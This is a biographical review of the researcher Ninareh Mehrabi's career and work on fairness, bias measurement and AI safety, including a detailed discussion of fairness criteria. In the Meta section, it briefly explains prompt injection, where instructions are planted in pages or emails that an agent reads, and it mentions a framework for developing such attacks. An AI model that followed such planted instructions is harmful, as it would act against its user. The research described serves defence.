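# Ninareh Mehrabi: research career from USC to Amazon and Meta

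## Career from USC to Amazon and Meta, and the records that show it

Ninareh Mehrabi is a computer scientist who works on bias and safety in machine learning. She earned her PhD in 2022 at the Information Sciences Institute (ISI) of the University of Southern California (USC). She then worked on responsible AI at Amazon, and by early 2026 she had moved to Meta. Researchers know her mainly as the first author of a 2021 survey of bias and fairness in machine learning. Her later papers are mostly about finding unsafe output in generative models and training models to avoid it.

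Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether a system's decisions or errors fall unequally on different groups or individuals, and how to correct this. Suppose a bank's model wrongly rejects 5 of every 100 creditworthy men and 15 of every 100 creditworthy women. The bank could miss this gap if it checked only overall accuracy, which can be high because it averages over everyone. A fairness researcher counts the errors for each group, looks for the cause of the gap, and tries to shrink it while keeping the model useful for lending. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual reason for studying fairness, which is that people now use such systems to make life-changing decisions.

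Red-teaming means testing a model by deliberately seeking inputs that produce unsafe output. The practice comes from cybersecurity, as OpenAI notes in *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024), and the testers may be a company's own staff, outside experts or automated systems. A tester who gets a chatbot to explain how to hurt someone has proved that the failure is possible, but red-teaming alone doesn't show how often ordinary users will run into it. Mehrabi started with fairness and took up red-teaming at Amazon, alongside some of the same people.

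### USC, 2018 to 2022

Mehrabi studied computer engineering and computer science as an undergraduate at USC, and came to ISI in May 2018 for what she expected to be a summer. She told ISI staff in an interview that she wasn't yet a PhD student then, and that a professor invited her to stay. She had planned to do her PhD on the main campus. She changed her mind partly because agencies like DARPA and IARPA (the research agencies of the US military and intelligence services) funded ISI's projects, and she thought that kind of work would be more challenging and rewarding. The interview also appeared as USC Viterbi's *ISI Spotlight* (2019), dated 29 August 2019, so she had begun the PhD by then.

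Her first project there was called "Understanding Group Biases". The team used machine learning to identify cultural groups and their values from online posts, first on Twitter and then also on Yelp and Reddit. She hoped that refugees and minorities would benefit if others understood their concerns better. In 2019 she won the best-poster award at ISI's graduate student symposium for work on network members with few connections. It was her first award as a PhD student.

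Her advisers were Aram Galstyan and Fred Morstatter, and she belonged to ISI's MINDS research group. ISI's *Alumni* (2023) dates her dissertation, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for a Complex World*, to 2022. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry, *Ninareh Mehrabi*, gives the same title, year and advisers. Both may well draw on the same university record, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, but nothing contradicts them.

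Amazon was already in the picture before she graduated. In a speaker biography from her student days, Underline's *Ninareh Mehrabi*, she holds a 2021–2022 Amazon Fellowship from a centre for secure and trusted machine learning that USC and Amazon run together. (Underline is a site that hosts recorded conference talks.)

### Amazon

Mehrabi's first job at Amazon was a postdoctoral position in Alexa AI, the group behind the company's voice assistant, which she started before finishing her PhD. USC's Center for AI in Society (CAIS) interviewed her when she was a "soon-to-be alumna" and already at Amazon. The interview is undated but must have taken place close to her 2022 graduation. In it she called her team "Trustworthy Alexa AI", while on her homepage it is Alexa AI's Responsible AI team. These are probably two names for the same group.

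She stayed in industry, but she hadn't settled on it at that point. She told USC CAIS that she was looking for faculty positions, had recently interviewed for some, and hoped to run her own lab someday. She also said that either path would do if she could see her research have an effect, whether in a company's products or through students and projects directly useful to society.

Mehrabi next became an applied scientist at Amazon AGI, the company's division for general-purpose AI, according to her homepage, which lists this as her current job and the Alexa post as her previous one. The exact date of the move is unclear, but it came after the 2022 postdoc and before January 2026, the date of the surviving copy of the page. The job title most likely dates from around 2024, since the newest papers on the page are from that year.

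Other biographies give an outdated job for Mehrabi. Underline's page for a talk on FLIRT, her red-teaming method, still lists her as an Alexa AI postdoc, though her homepage lists FLIRT as a paper at the 2024 EMNLP conference. ISI's alumni list, last edited in September 2025, still gives her "current position" as "Post Doc at Amazon". Institutes have little reason to track former students' job titles, and speakers often reuse old biographies, so these entries are good evidence that she once held a post but poor evidence of when she left it.

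Her homepage is more useful for seeing which co-authors she kept working with. It lists fourteen papers with their co-authors, seven from 2019 to 2022 and seven from 2023 and 2024. The table below gives counts for the co-authors who matter most for continuity. Its last column comes from a call for papers that the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) posted for a 2026 workshop Mehrabi is helping to organise.

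| Co-author | Papers 2019–2022 (of 7) | Papers 2023–2024 (of 7) | Affiliation in the 2026 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aram Galstyan | 7 | 7 | USC, Amazon AGI |
| Fred Morstatter | 7 | 0 | not an organiser |
| Greg Ver Steeg | 1 | 1 | not an organiser |
| Rahul Gupta | 0 | 6 | Amazon Nova RAI |
| Kai-Wei Chang | 0 | 5 | UCLA, Amazon Nova RAI |
| Palash Goyal | 0 | 5 | not an organiser |
| Richard Zemel | 0 | 4 | not an organiser |
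| Jwala Dhamala | 0 | 4 | Amazon Nova RAI |

Of her two advisers, Galstyan is on every paper in both periods, while Morstatter is on every paper up to 2022 and none after. This is probably because Galstyan works for Amazon as well as USC. The 2026 call doesn't establish when he started at Amazon, so it is only a guess that she went there because of him.

Gupta, Chang and Zemel are the new names, and they recur often enough to look like a standing team. Chang has a university post as well, at UCLA, which puts him in the same position as Galstyan: a professor with one foot in the company. ("Nova RAI" is presumably the responsible-AI group for Nova, Amazon's family of models.)

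Some of the newer co-authors also have ties to ISI. Elan Markowitz, the first author of one of the 2024 papers, finished an ISI dissertation under Galstyan and Ver Steeg in 2025, so the Amazon work drew on students from Mehrabi's old institute. ISI's alumni list also includes a Palash Goyal, who graduated in 2019 under a different adviser and went to Samsung. He is probably the Goyal in the table, but the only evidence is the matching name.

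### The TrustNLP workshops

Outside her jobs, Mehrabi's steadiest commitment has been TrustNLP, a yearly workshop on trustworthy natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. She had a paper there in 2022, and from 2023 she was one of its organisers. In the ACL Anthology, the field's archive of papers, the entry for *Trista Cao*, a fellow organiser, lists Mehrabi as an editor of the 2023 and 2025 proceedings. She also co-edited the 2024 volume, Ovalle, Chang and colleagues (2024), *Proceedings of the 4th Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing (TrustNLP 2024)*, from the meeting in Mexico City. The 2025 volume, from the meeting in Albuquerque, is Cao, Das and colleagues (2025), *Proceedings of the 5th Workshop on Trustworthy NLP (TrustNLP 2025)*.

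In 2024, the organisers argued that the workshop was needed because language models were spreading into areas like medicine faster than people were working out how to use them responsibly. ISI's catalogue lists that text under Chang, Ovalle and colleagues (2024), but gives its publication date as 1 January 1970, which many computer systems use when a date field is empty. Catalogue dates in general may therefore be unreliable.

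By 2026 the workshop's topics covered roughly the full range of Mehrabi's own work. The call for the sixth workshop, set for 4 July 2026 in San Diego, lists topics including measuring and treating bias, red-teaming and backdoor attacks, and detecting toxic language. It also lists thirteen organisers. Mehrabi and six of the others (Chang, Galstyan, Gupta, Dhamala, Cao and Anoop Kumar) had also edited both the 2024 and 2025 proceedings. Six of the organisers, including Galstyan, Gupta and Chang, were her co-authors on the 2023 and 2024 papers, so she still runs a workshop with some of her Amazon collaborators even though she now works for a competitor. The workshop's named sponsors are Meta, Capital One and Amazon, each of which employs at least one organiser.

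An editor's credit is solid evidence that Mehrabi helped run the workshop in a given year, but it doesn't show how thirteen people divided the work.

### Meta

The 2026 call is also the best evidence that she now works at Meta. It lists "Ninareh Mehrabi - Meta" beside colleagues who have known her for years. The organisers must have published it before the paper deadline of 5 March 2026. The January 2026 copy of her homepage still lists Amazon AGI.

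The announcement that lists Mehrabi as an organiser is probably a better guide to her current employer than her personal page, which seems to have been updated little since 2024. She or a close colleague has to supply her affiliation for each year's event. Her own page would ordinarily be the more reliable source, since she knows best where she works, but only if it were up to date.

The call gives the workshop's date as 4 July 2026 in one line and 4 July 2025 in another, which suggests that the organisers reused the previous year's text and didn't fix everything. If Mehrabi's affiliation had also been left over from that text, it would probably have been Amazon, not Meta. It is therefore safe to say that she was at Meta by early March 2026.

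*SWAN*, a 2026 preprint listed by ISI, does not prove that Mehrabi was still at Amazon when it came out, even though Galstyan, Chang and Gupta are among her co-authors. The paper is about hiding a detectable mark in the meaning of machine-written text, and Mehrabi is the last of its ten authors. The workshop call lists two of her other co-authors elsewhere, with Anil Ramakrishna at Meta and Christos Christodoulopoulos at the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator. The team seems to have partly dispersed before the paper came out. Research can take a year or more to appear, and even an affiliation printed under an author's name often refers to the place where she did the research, so it can be out of date on the day of publication.

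The call does not give Mehrabi's job title at Meta. Meta's own documents offer more detail about her work, if she is the "Nina Mehrabi" named in them. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, of 28 April 2026, covers the risks of Muse Spark, the language model behind its Meta AI assistant. It credits Nina Mehrabi under "Mitigation Teams" and cites her as a co-author of Prompt Siren (2025), a framework researchers use to develop prompt injection attacks and test defences against them. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

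The Nina in the safety report's credits is almost certainly the Nina who co-wrote Prompt Siren, because at least ten of that paper's twelve other authors are also in the credits.

Linking Nina to Ninareh is harder, but an old ISI profile helps a good deal. Magali Gruet's *Cloudwalkers cast highlight* introduces a "Nina Mehrabi" who appears in *Cloudwalkers*, a production on Amazon Prime Video. It describes her as a young ISI researcher who worked on bias in AI and whose interest in technology began with teaching robots to play soccer. Ninareh Mehrabi was also a young ISI researcher who worked on bias in AI. She told ISI in 2019 that she had discovered programming through robotics competitions as a teenager, and she told USC CAIS that a documentary had featured her research. ISI notes that some of the text in its articles may be AI-assisted, so Gruet's phrasing may not deserve much weight.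 Still, given the matching details, it would take a strange coincidence for these to be two people, so Ninareh Mehrabi has gone by Nina in public at least once.

For the first months of 2026, the records show a Ninareh Mehrabi at Meta who sometimes uses the name Nina, and a Nina Mehrabi at Meta who works on AI safety. The simplest explanation is that they are the same person, which is probable but unproven. Mehrabi isn't a rare Iranian surname, Nina is a common first name, Meta is a very large company, and Ninareh was still publishing under her full name in 2026, on *SWAN*. No document gives the two names together or describes the Meta researcher's background. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, from July 2026, includes the name "Nina Mehrabi" only in citations of the April report and Prompt Siren, so it isn't independent evidence. A Meta paper under her full name, or an updated homepage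 that lists Prompt Siren, would settle the question.

If it is right, she arrived at Meta earlier. Prompt Siren dates from 2025 and Meta hosts it among its research code, so she was probably at Meta, or at least working with its researchers, before the end of that year. Co-authorship doesn't prove she was employed there, since another co-author, Florian Tramèr, is a professor at ETH Zurich.

The Muse Spark credit would also place her in work that reduces risk. Meta describes its mitigations for chemical and biological risks as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, detecting and deterring people who keep making them, and monitoring for possible attackers over longer periods. Meta lists about forty people under "Mitigation Teams" and doesn't specify who did what.

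## The survey of bias and fairness in machine learning

Mehrabi wrote *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* early in her PhD with four ISI colleagues: Fred Morstatter, Nripsuta Saxena, Kristina Lerman and Aram Galstyan. They posted it online in August 2019, published it in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2021, and revised the online text as late as January 2022. Because it is a literature survey with no new experiments, its value depends on how well they chose and arranged other people's findings.

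The survey's leading example of unfairness is COMPAS, software that US judges use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones.

### A loop from data to algorithm to user

Mehrabi and colleagues list nineteen kinds of bias, some with subtypes, and assign each to one of three links in a feedback loop. Data shape an algorithm, its output affects what users do, and their behavior produces new data.

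COMPAS also illustrates how data can bias an algorithm. It used earlier arrests, including those of friends and family, as a stand-in for how dangerous someone is. Police watch minority neighbourhoods more closely and so make more arrests there, which raises residents' risk scores. The survey's term for this is measurement bias.

Search ranking is the clearest case of bias passing from algorithm to user. People assume that the top results are the most relevant and click on them, whether or not they are any good. Social bias is one example of bias passing from user to data. Someone who means to give a product a low rating sees that everyone else liked it and raises the score, so the site stores a rating that the person didn't quite believe. A search engine can complete the loop between data, algorithm and user. Its operator collects the clicks and uses them to rank the next results, which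 makes the top results more popular simply because they were on top.

Mehrabi and colleagues place individual biases in the loop less precisely than they define the loop. They put evaluation bias on the arrow from algorithm to user, but their example is face-recognition benchmarks made up mostly of light-skinned faces, which is a fault in test data. They admit that the biases are intertwined and that they put each one where they thought it had the most effect.

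In *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023) thought Mehrabi's loop was too narrow. They kept its three arrows and added two. One runs from user to user, as when a researcher's one-sided reading of the literature misleads colleagues. The other runs from data to user, as when an analyst mistakes a correlation for a cause. Their version follows a research project through six stages and lists over forty biases. It is probably the better checklist for researchers auditing their own work, while Mehrabi's loop suits a product that keeps learning from its users.

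Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski also define bias differently from Mehrabi and colleagues. They use it to mean systematic error, so a real and accurately measured difference between groups isn't a bias, however unfair it may be. Taken strictly, this definition would exclude what Mehrabi and colleagues call historical bias. Their example of historical bias is a 2018 image search that returned few female chief executives, when women ran only 5% of Fortune 500 companies. The results were accurate, but whether a search engine should reflect that fact is a question about values, which measuring error won't answer.

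### Definitions of fairness and how they conflict

The survey lists ten definitions of fairness. Most are fairness criteria, mathematical conditions that a system's decisions must meet to count as fair in a particular sense. The four that matter most here use the following notation. A is the protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race that people use to judge unequal treatment. It divides applicants into group 0 and group 1. Y = 1 means that an applicant is actually qualified, and Ŷ = 1 means that the system selects them. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) is the probability of selection for a member of group 0.

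Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equal opportunity concerns qualified applicants only. The share of them that the system selects, called the true positive rate, must be the same in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Equalized odds adds the same demand for unqualified applicants, whose selection rate is the false positive rate:

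P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for both y = 0 and y = 1

Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and 60 are qualified in group 0 and 30 in group 1. The table compares three ways of choosing among them. Each cell lists group 0 first, then group 1.

| Rule | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Qualified share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | 60%, 30% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
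| Best 45 from each group | 45%, 45% | 75%, 100% | 0%, 21% | 100%, 67% |
| Imperfect classifier with equal error rates | 56%, 38% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 86%, 63% |

The perfect classifier selects the 90 qualified applicants and nobody else. It satisfies equalized odds, but it selects 60% of one group and 30% of the other, so it fails demographic parity.

An employer with the same 90 places could restore parity by taking the best 45 applicants from each group. It would then reject 15 qualified applicants in group 0, lowering the true positive rate there to 45 out of 60, or 75%. In group 1, it would accept all 30 qualified applicants and 15 of the 70 unqualified ones, for a false positive rate of about 21%. These decisions would violate both equal opportunity and equalized odds, and 30 of the 200 would be wrong.

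Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, partly because of this drawback. They also objected that demographic parity doesn't guarantee fair treatment. The employer could pick the best 45 from group 0 and choose 45 at random from group 1, and the selection rates would still match. Equalized odds always permits a perfect classifier, but that is an advantage only if Y can be trusted.

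Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, doubted that it always does. Their definition starts from one person instead of group rates. A decision is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Write X for the person's other observed traits, and Ŷ[a′] for the decision the person would get if A were a′, with everything that A causes changing accordingly. Then, for every possible decision y and every group a′:

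P(Ŷ[a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[a′] = y | X = x, A = a)

Nobody can observe Ŷ[a′] directly, so calculating it requires a causal model, a set of assumptions about what causes what. In one of their examples, an insurer predicts accidents from whether a customer drives a red car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and crash more. People of a certain race also tend to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. Pricing by colour alone overcharges people of that race, even though the insurer never looks at race. In a simple linear model, adding race solves the problem because the insurer can then separate the preference for red associated with race from the preference associated with aggression.

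On this definition, even a perfect classifier can be unfair. Perhaps only 30 people in group 1 are qualified because prejudiced employers never let the others gain experience. Group membership would then be a cause of the missing qualifications, and selecting on qualifications would pass the injustice on. Or perhaps the recruiter advertised where few qualified members of group 1 would see it, in which case the classifier might be fair to everyone who applied. The table would look the same either way. Hardt and colleagues proved more generally that tests using only the joint statistics of A, Y and Ŷ can't distinguish some situations that people would intuitively judge differently. Counterfactual fairness can distinguish them, but using it requires defending a causal model, and reasonable people may draw different ones.

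A similar problem affects conditional statistical parity, another definition in the survey, which compares selection rates only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. Graduate programmes at the University of California, Berkeley, seemed to admit women at a lower rate than men, but within departments women did as well as men or slightly better. The overall gap arose because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Comparing applicants within departments seems right in that case. Mehrabi and colleagues also accept working hours as an explanation for the gap between men's and women's incomes in a widely used census dataset, which is more debatable. Someone applying Kusner's definition would want to know why the women worked fewer hours.

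Some conflicts between fairness criteria are unavoidable. The survey cites the best-known example, from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan. Their *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proved that, outside special cases, a risk score can't both be calibrated and have balanced errors across groups. A calibrated score means the same probability in every group, so 70% of people with a score of 0.7 turn out positive in each group.

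The last row of the table shows the yes-or-no version of the problem. The imperfect classifier has the same error rates in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. It selects 48 qualified and 8 unqualified people in group 0, and 24 qualified and 14 unqualified people in group 1. Being selected is therefore a much weaker sign of being qualified in group 1. That gap would close if both groups had the same share of qualified people, or if the classifier stopped selecting unqualified ones.

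### Remedies before, during and after training

Mehrabi and colleagues sort remedies for bias by what the engineer can change. Pre-processing alters the training data. For example, to reduce gender bias in software that works out whom a pronoun refers to, one team swapped the male and female words in the training text and trained the software on both versions.

In-processing methods change how a model is trained. In one method, engineers train a second network to predict the protected attribute from the first network's output, and train the first to be accurate while making the attribute as hard as possible to predict. The method aims at demographic parity if the second network receives only that output, and at equalized odds if it also receives the true outcome.

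Post-processing changes a model's decisions without changing the model, which may be the only option for a company that bought the model from someone else. Hardt and colleagues showed how to do this with the least loss of accuracy, using different thresholds for each group and sometimes randomizing decisions. As a crude example, suppose an employer buys the best-45 rule as a finished product and randomly rejects a quarter of the people it selects from group 1. That group's true positive rate drops to 75%, the same as group 0's, so equal opportunity holds. But the employer has rejected some qualified people in group 1 without selecting anyone else from group 0.

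The survey's evidence on how well remedies work is mixed. Removing gender bias from a translation system slightly improved its translations, but removing it from a language model made the model worse at predicting text. Gonen and Goldberg, whose 2019 paper the survey cites, argued that popular methods for removing bias from word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model) only hide it.

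### What a survey can establish

A literature survey can show that researchers use many definitions of fairness, some of them incompatible, but not which definition is right, since that depends on what a decision is for and whose loss matters more. It also can't show how common a bias is, because Mehrabi and colleagues chose the sources they thought most important, and a survey of bias tends to collect papers that found some. They report, for instance, that 87% of 2,399 people in a public genetic dataset were European, but this describes only one dataset. Their chart of papers by field and definition shows where researchers have been working, which may not be where bias is worst.

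"A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning" goes too far once, when it calls COMPAS "an exemplar of a discriminatory system" because of its unequal false positive rates. That judgment assumes an error-rate criterion, but the survey's own chapter on definitions leaves the choice of criterion open. Mehrabi and her coauthors also hope that a unified definition of fairness would help with the incompatibilities between existing ones. It's hard to see how, because the main incompatibility has been proved mathematically. A unified definition could at best tell people which criterion to give up in which setting.

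### Objections to formal criteria

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that enforcing equal error rates can hurt the groups it is meant to protect. If risk is distributed differently in two groups, an algorithm that estimates everyone's risk correctly will still tend to have different error rates in each. Equalizing them often means treating some low-risk people as high-risk, or the reverse. Corbett-Davies and Goel also object to ignoring protected attributes. Women typically reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that leaves out sex overstates women's risk. They prefer to estimate risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone.

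The philosopher Brian Hedden reached a related conclusion with a thought experiment, which *People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) describes before replying to it. Everyone receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and a predictor goes by the label. That seems perfectly fair. The people are then divided between two rooms. In room A, half the coins are labelled 0.1 and half 0.9, while in room B, half are labelled 0.4 and half 0.6. Half the people in each room can expect to throw tails. Of those who do, the predictor will wrongly forecast heads for 10% in room A and 40% in room B, so equalized odds fails although nobody has been unfair. Hedden examined eleven criteria and rejected all but calibration.

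Viganò and colleagues reply that a coin's label is a fact about that coin, which anyone could check by tossing it many times. A court can't measure a defendant's risk by releasing him repeatedly, so it scores him from other people's records. They argue that this conflicts with a person's right to be treated as an individual, and that group criteria may be necessary to compensate. Their argument limits Hedden's conclusion, since group criteria that are unnecessary for coins may be necessary for defendants. But it doesn't prove that any particular criterion is necessary, and it doesn't refute Corbett-Davies and Goel's statistical point, which also applies to scores built from other people's data.

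A better answer to Corbett-Davies and Goel is that the labels are arrests, so even the most accurate prediction carries over any skew in the policing. They accept this and suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, where they expect less distortion, but they deny that formal fairness criteria would repair bad labels. They are right about equalized odds, which takes the outcome Y from the same records. Kusner and colleagues make the same point about equal opportunity.

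### What generative models changed

The survey predates today's chatbots. Its short passage on language models describes a bias measure for recurrent neural networks, an older design. The measure compares how likely a word is to appear with female words and with male ones. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, has separate parts on bias in language models, in models that combine text with other media, and in image generators. As in the older survey, models acquire bias from training data and pass it on to the applications that people build with them.

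The fairness formulas are harder to apply to generative models. Equal opportunity and equalized odds both need a true outcome Y, and open-ended generation often has none. If someone asks an image model for a picture of a doctor, there is no correct sex for the doctor. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) extends the point to calibration, which can't be checked without Y. Demographic parity still seems to apply, because anyone can count the women in 100 pictures, but someone has to choose a target, such as half or the share among real doctors. Existing evaluations can measure how far a model is from the chosen target, but why that target is the fair one remains an open question, much as it did for the chief executives in the image search.

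Counting people also does not measure how well the model portrays them. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) proves that a model can satisfy existing fairness definitions for generators while its output for one group is far worse or less varied than for another. Its proposed replacement measures how far the model's output for each group is from the output it should produce, and controls all these gaps at once.

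Even where researchers agree on a measure, their results may not be comparable. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, blame ad hoc testing and propose a short "Fairness Card" on which researchers would state their prompts, their metrics and how they counted refusals. Mehrabi and colleagues had made much the same complaint, that it was nearly impossible to tell how a method built for one definition of fairness would do under another. Prompts and refusals now also vary from paper to paper.

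## Measurements of bias and experiments on attacks at USC

Besides the survey, Mehrabi and her USC colleagues produced original findings between 2019 and 2022, on systems that are now out of date. In her 2021 talk slides, *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Mehrabi sorted this work into auditing existing models and resources, attacking a model's fairness, and using explanations of a model's decisions to make it fairer.

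### Names that software misread

Named entity recognition is the task of finding names in text and labelling each one as a person, a place, an organisation and so on. In *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location*, Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues (2019) tested whether five widely used systems did this equally well for female and male names. They put each name from US baby-name data for 1880 to 2018 into nine short templates, such as "Charlotte is a person" and "Charlotte is going to school". They call the names census data, but the file comes from the Social Security Administration. They counted a missing label, or any label other than "person", as an error.

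Their main measure gives common names more weight. For girls born in a given year it is:

error rate = (girls whose names the system failed to label as a person) / (all girls in that year's records)

With the "is a person" template, all five systems had a higher weighted error rate for female names than for male names. When all names counted equally, error rates were still higher for female names in all but four comparisons, and those four were close. The team plotted the rates by year and gave no single figure for the gap.

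One system, Flair, labelled Charlotte as a place even in "Charlotte is a person", and parents gave that name to 12,940 American girls in 2018. The five most common girls' names of 2018 that Flair got wrong (Charlotte, Sofia, Victoria, Madison and Aurora) belonged to about 39,500 babies, compared with about 20,900 for the five most common boys' names it got wrong (Christian, Jordan, Roman, Kaiden and King).

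All five of those girls' names are also place names, so part of the gap may reflect which names girls and cities share. Mehrabi and her co-authors suspected the training data. Of the baby names that appeared in two standard training sets, 42% were female, compared with 62% of the distinct names in the records. Their measurements can't distinguish between these explanations. Scale AI's *If You're De-Biasing the Model, It's Too Late* describes something closer to an experiment, in which the company expanded one of the two training sets, CoNLL-2003, to correct its skew towards male names. It reported that a model trained on the new version was both less biased and more accurate. Scale AI was advertising its own product, but it did not change the model itself, so the result does support the training-data explanation.

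Software updates sometimes made the problem worse. When spaCy's medium-sized model went from version 2.0 to 2.1, its error rate rose about twice as much for female names as for male ones. CoreNLP 3.8 labelled the name Charlotte as a location, and version 3.9 labelled it as a city.

The team acknowledged that nine templates don't represent real text and that the names were all American. A test of gender alone can also miss poor performance on the names of a narrower group, such as Black women. VentureBeat's *Researchers claim bias in AI named entity recognition models* covers a separate study that looked at race and gender together.

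### Stereotypes in commonsense databases

Developers at the time often connected language software to a database of everyday facts that people usually leave unsaid. Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) examined two of these databases in *Lawyers are Dishonest?*. ConceptNet, which relies heavily on volunteers, stores facts as triples, such as (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest). GenericsKB consists of sentences from public websites, including "Lawyers are registered menace to society".

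The study concerns representational harm, which is harm done by how a group is portrayed, as when a database calls lawyers dishonest. This differs from the harm of being denied something, as when a bank rejects a qualified lawyer. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (2022), a survey of social bias in such databases, uses the study as an example of how to measure representational harm.

Mehrabi and her colleagues chose 329 words for groups, covering origin, gender, religion and profession, and collected the statements about each. They turned ConceptNet's triples into sentences and hid the name of the group, so that the classifiers' own prejudices wouldn't affect the result. Two classifiers then marked each sentence as positive, negative or neutral. One measured sentiment, the general tone of the words, and the other measured regard, which is how the sentence portrays the group. The prejudice score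 for a group t is:

O⁻(t) = 100 × (negative statements about t) / (all statements about t)

A matching score, O⁺(t), measures favouritism by counting positive statements. The team measured disparity between groups by the variance of these scores. The table gives the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, because it is in percentage points.

| | ConceptNet | GenericsKB |
|---|---|---|
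| Statements about the chosen groups | over 100,000 | about 30,000 |
| Positive or negative, by sentiment | 4.5% | 36.5% |
| Positive or negative, by regard | 3.4% | 38.6% |
| Sentiment classifier's agreement with human labels | 83.1% | 70.3% |
| Regard classifier's agreement with human labels | 75.4% | 60.9% |
| Standard deviation of negative regard across groups | 3 points | 15 points |

The statements were far more negative about some groups than others. There were many negative statements about "Muslim" and "politician", many positive ones about "teacher" and "CEO", and many of both kinds about "British".

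The 38.6% is a rough figure, because the regard classifier labelled far too many sentences as prejudiced. Crowd workers also labelled over 1,500 of the GenericsKB sentences, and they agreed with only a third of the classifier's negative labels. Since the classifier caught 81% of the sentences that the workers considered prejudiced, it must have marked about 2.4 times as many sentences as they did. The sentiment classifier marked fewer than the workers, but its total for GenericsKB was nearly as high as the regard classifier's. The overall scale is therefore probably about right, though individual labels are unreliable. The workers agreed only moderately among themselves, which is unsurprising because people differ widely over what is common sense.

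A bigger problem is that the study counts every non-neutral statement as an overgeneralization. It would probably count "Nurses help people recover" as favouritism, though few nurses would consider that statement harmful.

USC's news story left out most of these qualifications. Its headline put bias at up to 38.6% of "facts" used by AI, but that figure is a share of only the GenericsKB sentences about the chosen groups, and it counts both flattering and insulting sentences as biased. Mehrabi told Gruet (2022), in *‘That’s Just Common Sense’*, that the team had found "severe cases of prejudice and biases". She added: "Some results were so shocking that we questioned putting them in our paper."

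Some of the worst examples in the story come from COMeT, a language model that its developers trained on ConceptNet to generate new triples. When the team gave it the names of groups, it produced (muslim, Causes, terrorism) and (mexican, Causes, poverty). By the regard measure, about 22% of its statements were non-neutral, compared with 3.4% of ConceptNet's. Pei Zhou, who shared first authorship with Mehrabi, told Gruet that this amplification was alarming. The method may explain part of the increase. The team made COMeT complete all 34 of its relations for every group, including "Causes", whereas a triple gets into ConceptNet only if someone has a reason to add it. The team also tested a story generator that used ConceptNet, and for some religious groups up to 60% of its sentences were negative.

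As a remedy, the team then removed the ConceptNet triples that the classifiers had marked as positive or negative and retrained COMeT on the rest. Human raters judged 60.5% of the retrained model's statements neutral, up from 55.8%, but judged 49.9% valid, down from 55.8%. The neutral share by the regard measure rose only slightly, from 78.2% to 78.6%.

Much of COMeT's bias probably came from GPT, the language model its developers had started with, since filtering ConceptNet should have done more if ConceptNet had been the main source. In a follow-up study, *Where Does Bias in Common Sense Knowledge Models Come From?* (2022), Melotte, Ilievski and colleagues, including Mehrabi, trained COMeT on different combinations of three language models and two databases. The larger language models had more nuanced biases, but they were more biased than the smaller ones on some subjects, such as the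 usefulness of religions. Melotte and her co-authors attributed this to the greater knowledge that larger models pick up before they are trained on the database.

Weak measures also make it hard to tell whether a remedy has worked, as Angelie Kraft, who co-wrote *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, pointed out to AIhub in a 2022 article of the same name. In the COMeT test, for example, the same two classifiers chose what to delete and then scored the result, so the human ratings are better evidence.

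### Two repairs

Mehrabi's earliest bias paper is about bias against poorly connected users of social networks, rather than bias by gender or race. Community detection sorts users into groups by their connections, and it often leaves out people who have few. *Debiasing Community Detection* (Mehrabi, Peng and colleagues, 2019) tested two standard methods on Twitter users arguing about the 2016 US election and about Gamergate, a dispute over sexism and journalism in video games. Users counted as left out if they were given no group or one too small to study. One method left out 20% or 21% of users, depending on the dataset, and the other left out 69% or 95%. The paper's own method first finds the large groups from the network, then trains a classifier on what their members write and uses it to place everyone else. It left out nobody, but the classifier has to put each person in a group, so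 its accuracy is a better test. On the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missing assignments, it scored 0.478 on Gamergate and 0.787 on the election, compared with 0.434 and 0.753 for the better of the two older methods.

The other repair works on a model that is already trained. Mehrabi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions*, used a classifier that gives each input feature an attention weight, which sets how much the feature contributes. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded how accuracy and fairness changed, and then reduced the weights of the features that had made the model less fair. In one test, the model classified people as nurses or dentists from short biographies. It recognised nurses of one sex more often than the other, with a gap in true positive rates of 0.19. Reducing the weights of gendered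 words cut the gap to 0.03, while accuracy fell only from 0.958 to 0.951. The older remedy, removing those words before training, left a gap of 0.06.

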